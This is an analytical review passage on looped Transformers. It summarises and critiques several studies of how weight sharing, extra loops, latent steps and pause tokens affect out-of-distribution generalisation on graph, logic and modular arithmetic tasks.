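Looping separates the effect of computation from that of parameters. A one-layer block has the same number of weights whether it is looped twice or eight times, so extra weights can't explain why it does better with eight loops. With eight loops, it also applies as many layers as an ordinary eight-layer network of the same width. If it outperforms that network, the advantage must come from sharing weights, which gives the looped network one-eighth as many layer weights and makes every step use the same operation.

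A looped network can also run for more loops in testing than in training. In the permutation example, a network trained on three rounds of merging can do a fourth if it has learned a general merging step. But training on three rounds doesn't guarantee that it learns one. The step it learns may leave small errors that are harmless after three loops but make the answer wrong after ten.

### One hop per loop

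Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained small looped Transformers on three tasks. The networks had to determine whether a directed graph contains a path between two points, whether a nested logical expression is true, and whether a claimed relation between two people is correct, given shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob." They answered without writing intermediate steps, and during training Chen scored only the answer after the last loop.

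| | Graph paths | Nested logic | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem depth in training | 1–5 | 1–8 | 2–5 |
| Greatest problem depth in testing | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Loops in training | 5–8 | 4–16 | 1–12 |
| Vector length | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Weights, looped network | 0.2M | 1.0M | 1.0M |
| Weights, ordinary network | 0.8M | 6.4M | 4.0M |

In the graph task, each point could attend only to itself and the points directly connected to it, so information moved at most one hop per loop. The longest paths in training had five hops. The looped network solved paths of up to eight hops perfectly if it ran at least as many loops as there were hops. With one loop fewer than the number of hops, it did no better than chance. At ten hops, it fell to chance however many loops it ran. The ordinary fixed-depth Transformer got 77% right at six hops and did no better than chance at eight or more.

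This comparison may be weaker evidence for weight sharing than it seems. If the ordinary network had the same width and the same restriction on attention, its 0.8 million weights would amount to about six layers, too few to follow an eight-hop path at one hop per layer. That would explain its failure, and the experiment would then show that adding steps at test time helps, but not that shared weights learn a better rule.

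On the other two tasks, which had no such restriction, looping did not improve accuracy, though the looped network used far fewer weights than the ordinary one. On logical expressions nested more deeply than in training, the looped network averaged 95% and the ordinary one 97%. On longer chains of family relations, the looped network averaged only 60%, within two points of the ordinary one, and was close to chance at nine links.

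The network could run for 20 loops, so the collapse at ten hops did not come from too few loops. Widening the network improved accuracy at ten hops, which averaged 84% over five runs with vectors of length 256. At length 384, all five runs scored between 88% and 100%. No width did better than chance at twelve hops.

Chen's looped networks also needed the number of loops to be set externally. A version that learned when to stop used about three loops for one-hop paths but only about 4.5 for paths of eight to twelve hops, on which it scored at chance level.

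Training the network to give the final answer after every loop, rather than only the last, made it generalise worse. At vector length 256, accuracy at ten hops fell from 84% to chance, even when this extra objective made up only a tenth of the loss. These networks answered 65–69% of twelve-hop questions correctly after a single loop, although no information can travel twelve hops that soon. Chen suggests that they relied on features such as how many connections the starting point had. Ye and colleagues' two-layer networks learned a similar shortcut when trained on graphs with paths too long for them to trace. Requiring an answer before the necessary information can arrive seems to encourage the same kind of shortcut.

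### Extra loops on problems of the same length

Extra loops can help even when the test problems need no extra steps. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, used the k-hop task described earlier, in which each hop leads from a letter to the one that followed its previous occurrence. Their sequences had 12 letters from an alphabet of four, and every problem took four hops. They trained separate one-layer networks with between 1 and 48 loops. All the networks used vectors of length 256 and trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 256. The networks with more loops therefore used more computation, but they had the same number of weights and trained on the same number of examples.

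The researchers split the data by the sum of the positions that the four hops visit, which was even in every training example and odd in every out-of-distribution test example. Averaged over eight seeds, in-distribution accuracy was close to 100% with about two loops, while out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising until about 44 loops. Choosing the number of loops by in-distribution accuracy would therefore have given far too few.

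A network could take a shortcut by using the even sum as a clue. Once it has found three of the positions, it can infer whether the fourth is odd or even, which narrows down the answer in training but always misleads in the test. Networks with few loops may have relied more on such clues, though this is a conjecture.

Xue and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations, one of which is that repetition restricts which functions a network can compute. Suppose the rule moves A to B, B to C and C to A, and the training data includes only the first two moves. A network that applies its layers only once can fit both moves and still send C anywhere.

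Now suppose the network must produce each move by applying one function four times. With three points, any function leads into a cycle within two steps, so B and C, as results of four applications, must both lie on cycles. The function can't swap B and C, because four swaps would bring B back to B, and it can't leave them where they are, because B has to end at C. The cycle must therefore pass through all three points, and four steps round it must match one step of the rule. So the network has to send C to A, although that move never appeared in training.

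The result depends oddly on the number of repetitions. With three repetitions, the function cannot produce the rule, because three steps round a cycle of three lead back to the start. With five, a function that swaps B and C fits the training data but gets C wrong. Xue and colleagues prove that, for suitable numbers of points, nearly all sufficiently large numbers of repetitions guarantee the right answer, but their proof doesn't explain a steady rise in accuracy.

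Their regression example is closer to the experiment. It uses a single attention layer without softmax, with restricted weights and unlimited example points, and considers only even numbers of repetitions. When the training problems have spreads of 1 and 3 and the test problems have a spread of 2, two and four repetitions both give zero training loss, but the test loss per dimension falls from 1/9 with two to 1/225 with four. In their theorem on looping, Gatmiry and colleagues likewise found that repeating one step can generalise to new spreads.

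The other explanation allows the shortcut to remain available. It assumes that the network's output is the sum of a structured part and a shortcut part. The structured part works about equally well in and out of distribution, and it can express more with each loop. The shortcut part fits the training data but helps little on the test data, and training penalises it enough to keep it small when the structured part can fit the training data by itself.

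In the paper's numerical example, the structured part has to multiply an input by 2 but can multiply it by at most 1.1 per loop. With one loop, the shortcut makes up the shortfall in training but not in the test, where the loss is at least 0.81. Eight loops are enough, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14, and the test loss is then at most 0.056. The training loss is below 0.006 in both cases.

This account is coherent, but the experiment doesn't show that it applies to the trained networks. The researchers set weight decay to zero, so any penalty on the shortcut had to come from the training process itself. They also acknowledge that a natural shortcut that training doesn't discourage could persist through any number of loops.

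They found a similar pattern in written reasoning when they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from 2024 on polynomial problems. Accuracy on new polynomial problems peaked when training allowed 256 tokens per answer, while accuracy on arithmetic expressions, which were not in the fine-tuning data, kept improving up to 4,096 tokens.

### Latent steps, pause tokens and written proofs

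Adding computation does not always add sequential steps. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, compared several ways of giving a network more computation before it answers. They trained five versions of one four-layer Transformer, with vectors of length 256, on the same 400,000 problems. In each problem, the network is given statements of the form "A is B" and must choose which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The training problems required 3 to 6 hops, and the out-of-distribution problems required 7 to 12.

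One version answered directly, another wrote out a proof first, and a third received six identical pause tokens before answering. Pause tokens give the network more positions to compute in, but every position passes through the same four layers, so the number of sequential steps doesn't increase. The two latent versions had six thinking positions, and at each one they fed the last output vector back in as the next input, which sent it through all four layers again. When answering, one latent version could still attend to the problem, while the other could use only the six latent vectors.

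In distribution, the two latent versions were almost perfect, the pause-token version was slightly less accurate, and the proof-writing version was also accurate. The direct version did worse and varied more between seeds. On the longer problems, the latent versions were much more accurate than the pause-token and direct versions, and the proof-writing version was the least accurate.

The gap between latent steps and pause tokens suggests that sequential steps matter more here than extra computation, but the written proofs also added sequential steps. Cheng and Zhang found that the proof-writing version chose its first statement partly by how many connections each option had. They tested this with pairs of problems that had the same correct answer and the same number of connections at every point, but different first steps leading to that answer. Changing the first step strongly affected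 the proof-writing version but hardly affected the others. The direct and pause-token versions relied instead on the number of connections leading into each candidate.

The training and test problems differed in more than length. In the training graphs, the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming connections than the wrong one. The researchers built the longer test graphs by a different procedure, intended to remove such clues. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing the clue rather than from the extra hops. Testing all five versions on short problems built by the new procedure would help separate these causes.

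The strongest internal evidence that the network learned a general procedure comes from the version that answered from the latent vectors alone. Cheng and Zhang took pairs of problems that differed in one connection along the path and copied a latent vector from one run into the other. The copied vector could change the answer from early steps onwards if the differing connection was near the start of the path, but only at later steps if it was further along, as expected if the network searches outwards from the starting point. The network didn't need one step per hop, and its accuracy on longer problems hardly changed with five or seven thinking positions instead of six.

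Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the network that carried out the search. Keeping only 8 of its 20 attention heads and feed-forward stages during the latent steps preserved 90.9% of its choices on separate long problems. One of these heads finds statements by their first term and retrieves the second, so the network can use the same head for each new part of the search. These networks are closely related to looped Transformers, but they feed back one vector at a time instead of the whole sequence. Cheng and Zhang did not test looped Transformers.

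### What looping contributes on its own

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested looping combined with several other changes. (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson's tests of Transformer theories are a separate study.) Each problem defines a set of variables, some as numbers and others as sums, differences or products of earlier variables, all modulo 23. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128, and an answer counted as correct only if every variable was right.

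The best ordinary network had eight layers, and the best looped one applied a two-layer block four times, so both applied eight layers. The looped network had about a quarter as many weights in its layers and did slightly better, but both learned to solve only small problems, even in distribution. Networks that applied few layers did poorly even on the smallest problems. A Transformer trained to write out its steps had nearly perfect accuracy in distribution and some success on problems with up to about 40 variables.

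The researchers then added other mechanisms to the looped network. They increased the number of loops with the problem's depth and trained the network to have the right values at each stage. After each loop, they converted every position's vector into discrete symbols, such as a variable name and a value, and then back into a vector, so that small errors could not build up. They also corrupted some values during training to teach the network to correct mistakes.

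| Network | Loops grow with problem | Supervised stages | Vectors reset to symbols | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | no | no | solves only small problems |
| Looped | no | no | no | no | slightly better |
| Looped | yes | yes | no | no | extrapolates, but gradually declines |
| Looped | yes | yes | yes | no | much better on large problems |
| Looped | yes | yes | yes | yes | nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

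Most of the improvement came after the researchers added these other mechanisms. Since they introduced growing loops and supervised stages together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how an ordinary network would do with the same supervision. For every method, Altabaa and colleagues report the best configuration from a search. For the first two networks in the table, they chose it partly by accuracy on the larger test problems, so those scores are somewhat optimistic.

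Supervising each stage helped here but hurt in Chen's graph task, probably because the two studies asked for different things. Chen's version demanded the final answer after every loop. Altabaa and colleagues' loss after t loops was

Σ 1[depth(i) ≤ t] · ℓ(predicted value of i, true value of i)

where the sum runs over the variables i and the bracket equals 1 only if variable i can be computed within t steps. The network therefore never had to give a value before it could have worked it out, which removes one reason to guess.

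The trained network's internal operations fit the intended procedure. In a two-layer version, the first layer's heads copy the names of the variables in a formula, the second layer's heads use those names to fetch the values, and the last feed-forward stage adds the values modulo 23. The same operations work for variables near the start of a long problem and near the end. But the researchers designed the symbols around this task and supplied the intermediate values, so the experiment doesn't show that a looped network would learn this procedure from final answers alone.

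### Ordinary layers on the same problems

An informal experiment posted on an online forum illustrates how hard it can be to train ordinary layers to work one step at a time. Small Transformers learned to combine the six symmetries of a triangle, where the order matters. When trained only on the final answer, networks with shared weights usually learned to combine one symmetry after another. Ordinary eight-layer networks did so only partially or inconsistently, and the result depended on the random seed. In one successful ordinary network, the running results appeared at successive positions in roughly successive layers, and erasing them at the critical layer destroyed the network's accuracy.

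When training scored every token from the start, neither kind of network learned the sequential method. The author concluded that the ordinary networks had memorised a table of 46,656 answers. But they may instead have combined the six symmetries in pairs, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. That takes three rounds, and in the example shown, the answer began to emerge at the third layer. A search for running totals would miss this method. The experiment examined which procedure a network learns, but it didn't test whether that procedure generalises to lists longer than those in training.

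Success with extra loops is weak evidence that extra ordinary layers would help, because each added layer has to learn its own operation. Adding distinct layers inside the repeated block may still be useful. Altabaa and colleagues found that error correction worked only when the block had more layers, perhaps because the network has to find and repair earlier mistakes before it can compute the next values. The added layers allow more computation at each step, and repeating the block trains them at every step.
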